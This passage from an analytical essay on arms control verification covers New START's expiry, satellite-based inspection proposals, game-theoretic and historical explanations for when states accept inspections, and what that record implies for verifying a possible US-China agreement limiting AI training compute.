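Other experts think the limits had become outdated. According to NTI, the Pentagon puts China's warhead stockpile in the low 600s, nearly three times its size in 2020, and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that the United States needs to deploy somewhat more warheads because China's growing force gives it more targets to cover. Jane Vaynman, who wrote about the transparency-security trade-off with Coe and later advised the State Department, replied that Russia and China would then add warheads too, leaving the United States with the same problem.

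China's growth is a good reason to reconsider the limit of 1,550 warheads, but not to give up inspections. Long himself said that inspections had helped American intelligence understand Russian forces. A treaty with a higher limit could have kept inspections if Russia had been willing. But Russia had refused them since 2022 and was not offering them in 2025, so Trump's choice in early 2026 was only about the limits. Ending the treaty also did not bring China into talks. On the day it expired, the Chinese foreign ministry said China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations for the time being.

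### Counting warheads from orbit

In a Federation of American Scientists report, Morić and Korda propose using satellites for more of the inspection work, since Russia will not admit inspectors. Their proposed agreement, which could be a treaty or an informal arrangement, would keep New START's limits and bring back data exchanges and notifications. Each side would also prepare its weapons so that the other's satellites could inspect them.

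To check a silo, the inspecting country would choose one and name a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed over. Commercial satellite images might not be sharp enough to show whether there was a missile inside. In one commercial image of a submarine with its missile tubes open, which shows details down to about 30 centimetres, the shapes in the tubes could be missiles or watertight seals. American spy satellites take images at least three times sharper, as a classified photograph of a failed Iranian launch showed when Trump posted it in 2019.

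The host would paint a satellite-readable code on each bomber and mobile launcher. Radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and darkness, would monitor the bases between readings. The host could remove a mobile launcher's code when the launcher left on patrol, so that an enemy could not use the code to track it.

To let a satellite count the warheads on a chosen missile, a crew would remove the casing from the front of the missile and leave the re-entry vehicles in view. A re-entry vehicle half a metre wide at its base would be less than two pixels across in an image with 30-centimetre resolution, but five across at 10-centimetre resolution. Morić and Korda argue that the host would not need to cover the re-entry vehicles, because a satellite hundreds of kilometres away could not see how they were made.

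The method would miss some kinds of cheating. A satellite cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so it can only show the largest number of warheads a missile might carry. It passes over a site in only minutes. START's inspectors could watch the silo and nearby vehicles while a crew prepared the missile, but nobody would be watching between the request for a satellite photograph and the satellite's pass. The crew would need enough notice to uncover the warheads, and that may give them time to remove one too. Cloud could also obscure the photograph.

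Because nobody has to travel, the two sides could agree to many more checks. In the earlier example, where 15 of 300 missiles carry extra warheads, 40 random checks would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of the 15, compared with 40 per cent for ten checks. This advantage disappears if the host can remove the extra warheads from a missile before the satellite arrives.

Stored warheads are even harder to monitor. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the roads to a storage site, because a passing truck would shift the chains and a radar satellite could detect the change. They accept that someone could still move a few weapons unseen. New START did not solve this problem either, because its inspectors could not enter warhead storage sites.

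Morić and Korda cite the State Department's January 2025 finding as evidence that remote monitoring can detect large violations even without the host country's help. But as far as anyone knows, there was no large violation to detect. The finding shows that analysts were confident, which is weaker evidence than catching a violation would have been. The analysts were also still drawing on what inspectors had learned before 2020.

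The proposal would make an agreement easier for Russia to accept, but it would not meet the conditions Putin set in 2023, which were about Ukraine, Britain and France. It also depends on the data exchanges that Russia stopped then. But a government could publish commercial images of a suspected violation without exposing its own spy satellites. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that states could go further and voluntarily demonstrate their compliance without a treaty.

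### Fewer new agreements with inspectors

New START was one of very few recent agreements with strong verification. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, studied 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They found that governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements had no oversight.

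These figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and depend on how the team classified each agreement. The team defined verified compliance as checking by an independent body with rights of access, such as the IAEA. But its examples include the INF Treaty and START, under which each side used its own inspectors, and even SALT, which had no inspectors.

Counting new agreements also leaves out the growth of old ones. Most of the 140 Additional Protocols came into force after 2000, and the OPCW still inspects chemical plants every year. But the low count for the 2000s fits other evidence from that decade. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol, and the Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own. The decline is clearest in agreements between rival powers to limit their own weapons.

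## What made each step acceptable

Verification became more intrusive between 1972 and 1997, but not steadily. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the changes to practical experience, new technology and, at times, the discovery of gaps in the existing system. These factors do not explain why a government that had refused inspectors for decades accepted them when it did. The table compares the main cases.

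| Case | What was opened | What stayed hidden | Who consented | Political change just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Silos and submarines, to satellites | Factories, stored missiles, warheads | Both governments | Soviet Union caught up in missile numbers |
| Stockholm, 1986 | Large army exercises | Garrisons, the inside of vehicles | 35 states | Gorbachev took power in 1985 |
| INF, 1987 | Listed bases, two factory gates | Unlisted sites, factory interiors | Both governments and the countries hosting bases | Gorbachev's rise; Reagan weakened at home |
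| Test protocols, 1990 | The ground beside large test explosions | Bomb designs, small tests | Both governments | Cold War ending |
| CFE, 1990 | Listed army and air force units | Sensitive points, forces east of the Urals | 22 states | Communist governments fell in eastern Europe |
| START, 1991 | The front ends of missiles, under covers | Warhead designs, unlisted plants | Both governments, then four Soviet successor states | Cold War over, Soviet Union in crisis |
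| Iraq, 1991 | Any site, in law | Palaces and security offices, in practice | The UN Security Council imposed it | Defeat in war |
| South Africa, 1993 | Almost any site | Foreign suppliers, delivery systems | The government | De Klerk began the transition from apartheid |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Declared plants, and any other site on challenge | Trade secrets, covered equipment | Governments, with industry's support | Cold War over; Iraq had used gas |
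| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Places beyond declared nuclear material | Commercial and some security secrets | Each country separately | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme |
| New START, 2010 | Listed bases, the warhead count on each missile | Factories, stored warheads | Both governments | New presidents in both countries |
| Retreat, 2020–2026 | Nothing after inspections stopped in 2020 | All sites | Russia refused to resume | Pandemic, then war in Ukraine |

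In every agreement except the one imposed on Iraq, the host country helped decide what would stay hidden, and Iraq kept things hidden by blocking inspectors. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because something important happens in most years and anyone who knows the outcome can find an event that seems to have caused it. A good explanation also has to account for the cases where states refused.

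### A bargain between detection and danger

Coe and Vaynman explain both with the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. The monitor can respond to arming with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, all of which the model treats as "conflict". In each period the two states divide a prize worth 1. The conditions for a deal are easier to read in slightly simplified notation:

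| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | Discount factor: what a benefit in the next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| *k* | Cost of trying to arm for one period | 0.05 |
| *λ* | Chance that one period's attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| *τ* | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt in one period | To be found |
| *N* | What conflict is worth to the arming state once it has armed | 9 |
| *P* | What the arming state gets if the monitor punishes it for cheating | 3 |
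| *Q* | What the monitor gets if the deal collapses | 6 |
| *S* | Surplus from a deal: 1 ÷ (1 − *δ*) − *P* − *Q* | 10 − 3 − 6 = 1 |

The whole stream of future prizes is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. With these numbers, the two states end up in conflict if they have no deal. If the monitor tolerated its rival's arming, the cost of arming would leave about 9.74 to share. But the monitor would want at least 6 and the arming state could expect 4, which adds up to more than is available.

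A deal without inspections is possible if:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*N* − *P*) − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat for one period. The left side is the surplus at stake, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, either by the monitor or because the new weapon is ready and everyone can see it. In the example, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (9 − 3) − 0.05, or 0.49. The left side is 0.09 + 0.81*τ*, so even far from perfect monitoring can support a deal if it has about a 49 per cent chance of detecting cheating in each period.

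Inspectors might achieve this if satellites cannot, but they also learn things that would help the monitor in a conflict. Suppose inspections raise the value of conflict to the monitor from 6 to 6.3 and lower it for the arming state from 3 to 2.7. The surplus is still 1, but punishment is now worse for the arming state, so it has more to gain by arming first. The temptation rises to 0.517, and the required chance of detection rises to about 53 per cent.

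A deal with inspections must also meet a second condition:

1 + *δM* − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*C*] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − *δ*)

Here *M* is what conflict is worth to the monitor while its inspectors have access. *C* is what the arming state gets without a deal, which is 3 in the example. The prize has to be large enough to give the monitor at least what it could gain by attacking while the other state is open to inspection, and the arming state at least what it could gain by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm.

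When *M* is 6.3, the left side is 9.86, which is below 10, so a deal is possible. Once *M* passes about 6.46, the left side exceeds 10, and better detection cannot make a deal possible because *τ* does not appear in this condition.

Suppose the two states are choosing among three kinds of monitoring:

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | *M* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 40% | Not applicable | No deal, because cheating pays |
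| Inspectors at listed sites | 60% | 6.3 | Deal |
| Inspectors anywhere | 95% | 6.6 | No deal, because access is too dangerous |

This is roughly how Coe and Vaynman explain the INF Treaty, in which the two governments settled for inspections of listed sites instead of "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The model also shows why weapons that a state can build quickly are harder to limit. If the chance of success per period were 15 per cent instead of 10, a deal without inspections would require about 82 per cent detection. Coe and Vaynman reach similar results in their appendix when both states can arm and both can be monitored.

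The model fits the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft. Inspectors could have checked those limits, but Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

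Among the cases since 1972, the trade-off explains SALT well, along with Iraq's obstruction and the safeguards on civilian nuclear plants, where inspectors see few other military secrets. It also fits South Africa, which was giving up the weapons that inspectors wanted to investigate.

The trade-off is less useful for explaining timing. Coe and Vaynman say that by 1987 both sides had come to see the danger from inspections as mild, but their model does not explain why they changed their minds. The reasoning also risks being circular if a trade-off is judged severe because the talks failed. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this by citing what officials said privately before an agreement, as in the British cabinet papers.

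The model also assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms, but American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests produced them for years. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make deals harder, because a state that had complied might still be punished.

One proposal is to give access to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if that party can keep secrets, and the inspectors in Iraq could not. Special equipment may also help. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a way to confirm that an object contained weapons-grade plutonium without showing inspectors the secret measurements. This reduced the danger of inspections, but the project never led to any, or to an agreement. Mayhew and colleagues blame fading political interest and unresolved questions, such as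 how inspectors could know that the equipment was genuine.

### Uncertainty about a rival

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) uses political upheaval to explain the timing of arms control agreements. She argues that events such as a new leader or mass unrest in one country make other governments less sure of what it will do. Governments that were certain it would cheat may now think a deal is worth the risk, if it comes with intensive monitoring. She calls this "risking". Friendly governments that previously relied on informal understandings may respond to the same uncertainty by "hedging", with a written agreement and light monitoring.

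The level of monitoring depends on a government's beliefs. Suppose a deal with an honest rival is worth 10 points, while a deal with a cheat loses 10. Inspections reduce the loss from a cheat to 4, but take away 1 point because they require money and expose secrets.

| Chance that the rival is a cheat | Value without inspections | Value with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −8 | −3.6 |
| 60% | −2 | +0.6 |
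| 10% | +8 | +7.6 |

If a government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its rival will cheat, no deal is worth making. At 60 per cent, a deal with inspections becomes worthwhile, even though the government still thinks its rival will probably cheat. At 10 per cent, the drawbacks of inspections outweigh their benefits. A government can therefore accept a deal without trusting its rival, as long as it is no longer almost certain that the rival will cheat.

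Vaynman's book describes Reagan's advisers arguing on 10 September 1987 about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Officials in Moscow had written memos in late 1986 about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales and his party's losses in Congress. Each side had reason to wonder whether the other was changing, and they signed a treaty with heavy monitoring in December 1987.

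Her theory fits the INF Treaty and the Stockholm Document well. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 looks like hedging, since Bush and Putin were both fairly new presidents, relations were good and the treaty had no inspections of its own. SALT I fits poorly, because the two governments were hostile and the agreement relied on satellites. The theory also explains little about the Additional Protocol, which followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme rather than upheaval inside a rival state.

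The early 1980s are a harder test of Vaynman's claim that upheaval makes agreements more likely. The Soviet Union had three new leaders between November 1982 and March 1985, but the talks on intermediate-range missiles broke down under the first and did not resume under the second. Only the third, Gorbachev, agreed to inspections. Two failures do not refute a claim about likelihood, but they suggest that a new leader's aims matter, not just other governments' uncertainty about them.

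### Who decides what is adequate

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that governments agree on verification when important groups at home and abroad want the treaty and think workable verification will not cost too much. Opponents can demand more verification than the other side will accept, or claim that any feasible system is too weak.

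Her history ends when the Reagan administration announced that a complete test ban was not an American priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified, an objection that better seismometers could not overcome. Countries have since built a worldwide network of monitoring stations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, and much of it operates today. But the US Senate rejected the treaty, and it has never entered into force, so nobody can use its provisions for on-site inspections.

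The official American standard for verification also changed. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, Paul Nitze, an American negotiator in the INF talks, said verification was effective if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. During the START talks, Secretary of State James Baker added that it should also detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Politics may have contributed to this change, but START's numerical limits also made small violations possible in a way that the INF ban did not.

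In 1985 SIPRI concluded that there was no general answer to how much verification is enough, and that governments had to negotiate the level for each agreement. Its study also warned that people tend to use evidence to support what they already believe. More inspections may therefore do little to persuade a treaty's firmest opponents.

Presidents can sometimes win over a treaty's opponents by means other than inspections. *The Ratification Premium*, an article on American arms treaties, argues that when dovish presidents cut weapons under a treaty, increases in weapons outside it partly offset the cuts. A senator's vote may therefore reflect a bargain over those increases as well as the quality of the inspections.

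Gallagher's approach explains the test-ban disputes, the Senate's conditions on the chemical treaty, and the American rejection of the biological protocol well. It also helps explain Stockholm, where Gorbachev had to overrule his generals. But the claim that governments reach agreements when powerful people want them comes close to restating the outcome. It is convincing only where we have separate evidence of what people wanted, such as Gaffney's admission that some officials valued CORRTEX's limitations.

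Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult mainly because the trade-off between verification and secrecy is severe. If inspections threatened no secrets, they argue, each government could grant enough access to satisfy the other side's hawks. This is too optimistic, because some hawks opposed the arms limits themselves. But domestic politics alone cannot explain why the intelligence agencies, which were not simply trying to block a treaty, objected to inspections at particular sites.

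### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare technologies instead of governments. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, monitors need closer access. If the technology is everywhere, that access reveals more secrets. The authors classify 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases:

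| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for a deal | 16 cases, such as warships and tanks. Deals use remote monitoring or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognize | 6 cases, such as nuclear and chemical technology. Deals may need intrusive inspections | 5 cases, such as cyber weapons and drones. Almost no deals |

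Anti-satellite weapons show how hard the last group is. American and Soviet talks on banning them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration acknowledged that inspections could help in principle but judged the risk to other secrets unacceptable.

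During the last round of these talks, from 1987 to 1989, the same two governments accepted inspectors for missiles under the INF agreement but failed to agree on satellites. This is good evidence that technology matters, but it is weaker because Reagan also wanted to build missile defences, which gave him another reason to avoid limits on weapons in space.

Vaynman and Volpe attribute SALT's success after the failed 1964 freeze to the growing difference between Soviet military missiles and space rockets. In the early 1960s, the two used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971, American analysts could easily tell them apart, because the rockets had developed differently and the military had put its missiles in silos. Coe and Vaynman instead credit better satellites. The two explanations are hard to separate, because silos also made missile launchers easier for satellites to count.

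The classification involves judgement. It puts chemical weapons among narrow military technologies, although the civilian chemical industry is enormous. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as support for the theory because it has no effective verification, even though the theory predicts no agreement at all for weapons in that group. The theory explains which weapons governments can limit better than it explains when they will limit them. The SS-20 was no easier to distinguish in 1987 than in 1983, and nuclear technology did not suddenly become easier to inspect in 1997.

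### Comparing the explanations

The following ratings are rough judgements, based on how well each explanation accounts for both the access and its timing.

| Case | Trade-off | Uncertainty | Domestic politics | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Good | Poor | Partial | Good |
| Stockholm | Partial | Good | Good | Poor |
| INF | Good | Good | Partial | Partial |
| CFE and START | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial |
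| Chemical weapons | Good | Partial | Good | Partial |
| South Africa | Good | Partial | Good | Poor |
| Iraq | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Additional Protocol | Partial | Poor | Partial | Partial |
| Biological protocol | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Retreat | Partial | Poor | Partial | Poor |

The explanations are partly compatible. Technology affects how much access monitors need, and the trade-off determines whether that access is safe. New leaders can change what a government considers safe, and domestic opponents can still defeat an agreement that would have worked.

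None of these explanations fully accounts for the retreat. Missiles were no harder to recognize in 2022 than in 2011, so technology explains little of it. The trade-off explains part of Russia's refusal to admit inspectors in 2022. Because the United States was arming Ukraine, whatever American inspectors learned at Russian bases might do Russia more damage than before, which the model represents as a rise in *M*.

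But this does not explain why Russia also stopped sending notifications, or why the United States declined in 2026 to continue limits that no longer required it to admit inspectors. The model includes only two countries, so it leaves out China, whose growing arsenal had made an agreement with Russia alone less valuable to Washington.

Political change did not produce a new treaty either. President Biden agreed to extend New START two weeks after taking office in 2021, but Trump's return in 2025 did not lead to a replacement. Domestic politics helps explain the American decision, since some members of Congress wanted the treaty to end, but it explains less about Russia, where Putin was in charge throughout.

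### The case against arms control

Sceptics think that peace makes agreements possible, and that scholars have this backwards. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that negotiations cannot by themselves improve relations between rivals. Keith Payne's foreword quotes the strategist Colin Gray: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" In this view, governments can reach agreements once hostility has eased and they need them less, but hostile governments keep the weapons they consider essential and break limits that become inconvenient.

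Dodge points out that the Soviet Union greatly increased its strategic warheads after signing SALT I. The agreement did not limit warheads, but this is a fair criticism of anyone who expected it to end the arms race. She also says that the United States halted nuclear tests and delayed new weapons after the Cold War, while its rivals did not. That is a stronger argument against unilateral restraint than against treaties with inspectors.

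Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that governments have made agreements both when relations were good and when they were bad. They cite the INF Treaty, which came out of a tense period, and SALT I and the Moscow Treaty, which came out of calmer ones. They also note that Soviet violations of earlier agreements did not prevent the INF Treaty or START. The Soviet Union had built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, for example, and did not settle the matter with the United States until 1989.

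The INF Treaty offers some support to both sides of this debate. Relations in 1987 were much better than in 1983, as Gray would expect, but American officials were still arguing about Soviet intentions and the Cold War was not over. The table at the start of this section shows that nearly all the voluntary agreements that let rivals inspect each other's forces came after relations had begun to improve, which supports the sceptics on this point. It does not show that the inspections added little, because a government cannot learn how many warheads are on a missile from better relations alone.

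The years since 2020 are a rough test of what inspections add. After losing its inspectors, the United States still had its satellites but reported that it could not confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit. Egel and Vaynman add that governments can share information from a treaty more easily than secret intelligence. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States used information from those flights to respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, although Russia had been violating the treaty.

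Sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that the cuts themselves depended on treaties. Former members of the Warsaw Pact would probably have scrapped many of their tanks without one. Governments often sign limits they already expect to keep, so a good compliance record does not show how much a treaty changed their behaviour.

### Scoring the inspections

In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) gave each of 31 agreements a single verification score to test whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification. They built the score during a research event in April 2026. It combines six features: the number of inspection mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections happen automatically or on request, the provisions for national technical means, and the phases of the agreement that monitoring covers. Users can change the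 weight of each feature and see how the ranking changes.

The adjustable weights are useful because the ranking can depend on them. In an invented example, the INF Treaty scores 9 out of 10 for depth of access and 2 for independence, since each side used its own inspectors, while the chemical treaty scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, the chemical treaty ranks higher, by 7 to 5.5. If depth counts for three-quarters, the INF Treaty ranks higher, by 7.25 to 6. No fact about either treaty could settle which weights are right.

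Independence is especially awkward to include because most hosts find a rival's officers more threatening than international staff. A higher score for independence can mean verification that is stronger but less intrusive.

Scores based on treaty texts also miss what happens in practice. In 2024, New START still provided for 18 inspections a year, but none took place. No government has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A list of signed agreements leaves out failures, such as the talks on anti-satellite weapons, so it cannot show which demands for access made a deal impossible. Vaynman and Volpe's data are more useful for that question because they include failed negotiations.

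## What the record predicts for AI agreements

The United States and China have not agreed to any verified limit on AI, so the historical explanations can only be applied to a hypothetical agreement. Daley, who recounted the test-ban dispute over three or seven inspections, describes a useful one. Neither country could carry out a training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation unless it declared the run in advance and let the other country monitor it. In a training run, a developer creates an AI model by running many specialized chips together for weeks or months.

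This agreement is meant to warn each government before its rival has a much more powerful model. It would not stop either country from building anything. National laws would make AI companies and data-centre operators keep records that would show any tampering. A secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if the two did not match. Daley assumes that both governments want the warning and asks whether they could verify the declarations.

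### Counting chips as SALT counted silos

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that 10²⁶ calculations was emerging as the threshold above which governments would look more closely at a training run. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a run at the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the 29,000 chips would draw about 43 megawatts. Belfield thought the largest run possible by 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

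Satellites can find buildings with very large power supplies, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or running a military simulation. The SALT negotiators limited missile launchers because satellites could count them more easily than the missiles themselves. An early AI agreement would probably apply to chips or large data centres, because governments could count those more easily than training runs.

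However, developers can divide a training run between data centres, which no country could do with a missile silo. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. In the example above, six such sites would need about 96 days if communication between them caused no delay. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factories that make them rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so this might work better than it would for most weapons. But as with START's count of mobile missiles, it would miss anything a country had hidden before monitoring began.

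The threshold would also become outdated. If better methods let developers train an equally capable model with a third of the computation, a run that had needed 29,000 chips would need fewer than 10,000 and fall below the limit. Daley adds that some models become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run. After SALT capped launchers, both countries put more warheads on each missile. A limit on training would probably give AI developers a similar reason to improve whatever it did not count.

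### Measuring a run without reading the model

At Votkinsk, inspectors could identify a banned missile from a difference of 20 centimetres, without learning how the permitted missile worked. Under Daley's agreement, inspectors would need to know how much computation a training run used, but not what the model had learned.

One method is to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 3.5 million of those, the remaining 1.5 million are about half of what a run at the threshold needs. But two such data centres would have 3 million unexplained chip-days between them, which is enough. Inspectors would have to add up the gaps across the whole country, and a small error at each site could hide a large run.

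Inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing by repeating a sample of the declared work in a separate data centre that both countries trusted not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart say creating such a centre would be "a tall order".

Their proposal to limit the connections between chips is closer to the X-ray at Votkinsk. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions only has to send out text. An operator could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly within each group but only slowly with the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to enter the building.

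Fujimoto and Benz (2026) object in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts could check against objective standards. AI researchers have no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. This is a serious problem for any treaty that bans dangerous models. It matters less for Daley's agreement, because the parties would be measuring computation, which is a physical quantity. But computation is only loosely related to the danger.

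### What inspectors could do now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that the models involved follow the rules, that no chips in known data centres did undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever check was easiest to evade. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false records at known sites but only 30 per cent of hidden sites, a government that hid a site would have a 70 per cent chance of success.

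Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, or "layers", that could each cover all four parts.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Needs more research, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs more research, but might fit existing chips |
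| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did | Needs more research and trusted data centres for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and whether they are loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but staff may lie |
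| National intelligence | Each country uses spies and intercepted communications | In use already, but its effectiveness is unclear |

They think a state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers and governments have made substantial progress. They treat satellite images as a supplement, because finding a data centre is much easier than learning what it does.

Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras that would show whether any were removed. Most other methods they review need years of research. They expect physical access can often replace technology that is not ready, so governments with enough political will could verify many agreements soon.

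The INF Treaty gives this claim some support, since the inspectors at Votkinsk checked missiles by hand for about 20 months before their X-ray machine worked. But those governments had already agreed to admit inspectors, whereas in 1972 they had used technology to replace access. Access has usually been harder to obtain than equipment. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will from the start, so they show what two governments could do if both were willing, but not that either would be.

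### Better monitoring and the fear of spying

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Even reports with little detail on chip use, collected over time, might reveal how often a company runs experiments. Records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing supply is. Analysts who combined these with data on power use, hiring and shipments could estimate when the next model was due. The host would also have to worry about what future AI systems could learn from records the other side had kept.

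A government that feared spying would hand over less data. The other side would then be less certain about compliance, and opponents of the agreement there could use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks would require more access, which would make the first government more worried about spying.

Something like Daley's feedback loop occurred when the Soviet Union began encrypting its missile telemetry. But better satellites had helped make SALT possible, probably because silos were much harder to hide than radio signals. For AI, this suggests that the loop would affect companies' computing records much more than it would affect counts of large data centres.

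Daley proposes designing each monitoring channel so that the host can check what it collects and what the other side keeps and learns. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the method works against a hostile state. Daley also wants experts from both countries to test possible ways of cheating before politicians argue about them. This would at least make it harder for an opponent to present every imaginable way of cheating as a fatal flaw.

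Even a list of data centres carries some risk. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) points out that nearly all countries have disclosed the locations of their civilian nuclear facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union did the same for their missile bases. But both superpowers also had submarines and mobile launchers that could survive an attack on those bases, whereas data centres cannot move. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence in which countries would sabotage any rival's bid to dominate AI. If governments adopted it, a country that declared its largest training runs would also be showing its rivals what to sabotage.

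### Whether AI companies would agree

Chemical companies helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they expected new rules anyway and wanted to influence them. Krawec thinks AI developers might similarly publish more about their models to avoid stricter laws. They already publish "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and risks. She thinks fuller voluntary reports are moderately feasible, but that confidential lists of all the hardware in each data centre are unlikely for now because no international body could require them. Anyone with funding could build a public database of AI news, research and chip shipments without the companies' consent, although it would be incomplete.

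AI companies have more to lose from an inspection than most chemical companies did. A chemical inspector could check quantities and records without learning the process that made a plant valuable. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The weights are stored on the machines that inspectors would want to monitor.

Belfield suggests that governments could let companies buy large numbers of advanced chips only if the companies accepted oversight. This resembles the trade ban that gave American chemical companies a reason to support ratification. Belfield's incentive would be harder to use with Chinese companies, because the United States already restricts their chip purchases. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened those rules again, including for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,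 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own. If China succeeds, American chips will be a weaker incentive, and China's chips will be harder for Americans to count.

Chemical companies also tried out inspections before they had to accept them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes for AI, including voluntary ones with companies. The chemical precedent suggests that such pilots are more likely than reassurances about confidentiality to persuade companies to accept verification.

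### Who should inspect, and what should trigger a visit

*Who Watches?*, a study by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre's research event, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification arrangements between two countries. In agreements with more members, international bodies carried out inspections in almost half of the arrangements. They also handled 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections. The team recommends that governments begin with bilateral arrangements to oversee AI laboratories and build an international inspectorate later.

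Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization, modelled on the OPCW, for a treaty with many members. The organization would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when a member asked or the data looked unusual. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse a powerful country or its ally.

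Triggering inspections automatically would address the main reason given for the lack of challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A host government might also find an automatic demand easier to accept, since nobody has accused it of cheating. But the parties would have to decide what counts as unusual, and false alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose the system checks 200 data centres every week and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the results. It would trigger about 104 unnecessary visits a year, almost six times as many inspections as New START allowed. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent, there would be about ten, but the system might then miss more real violations.

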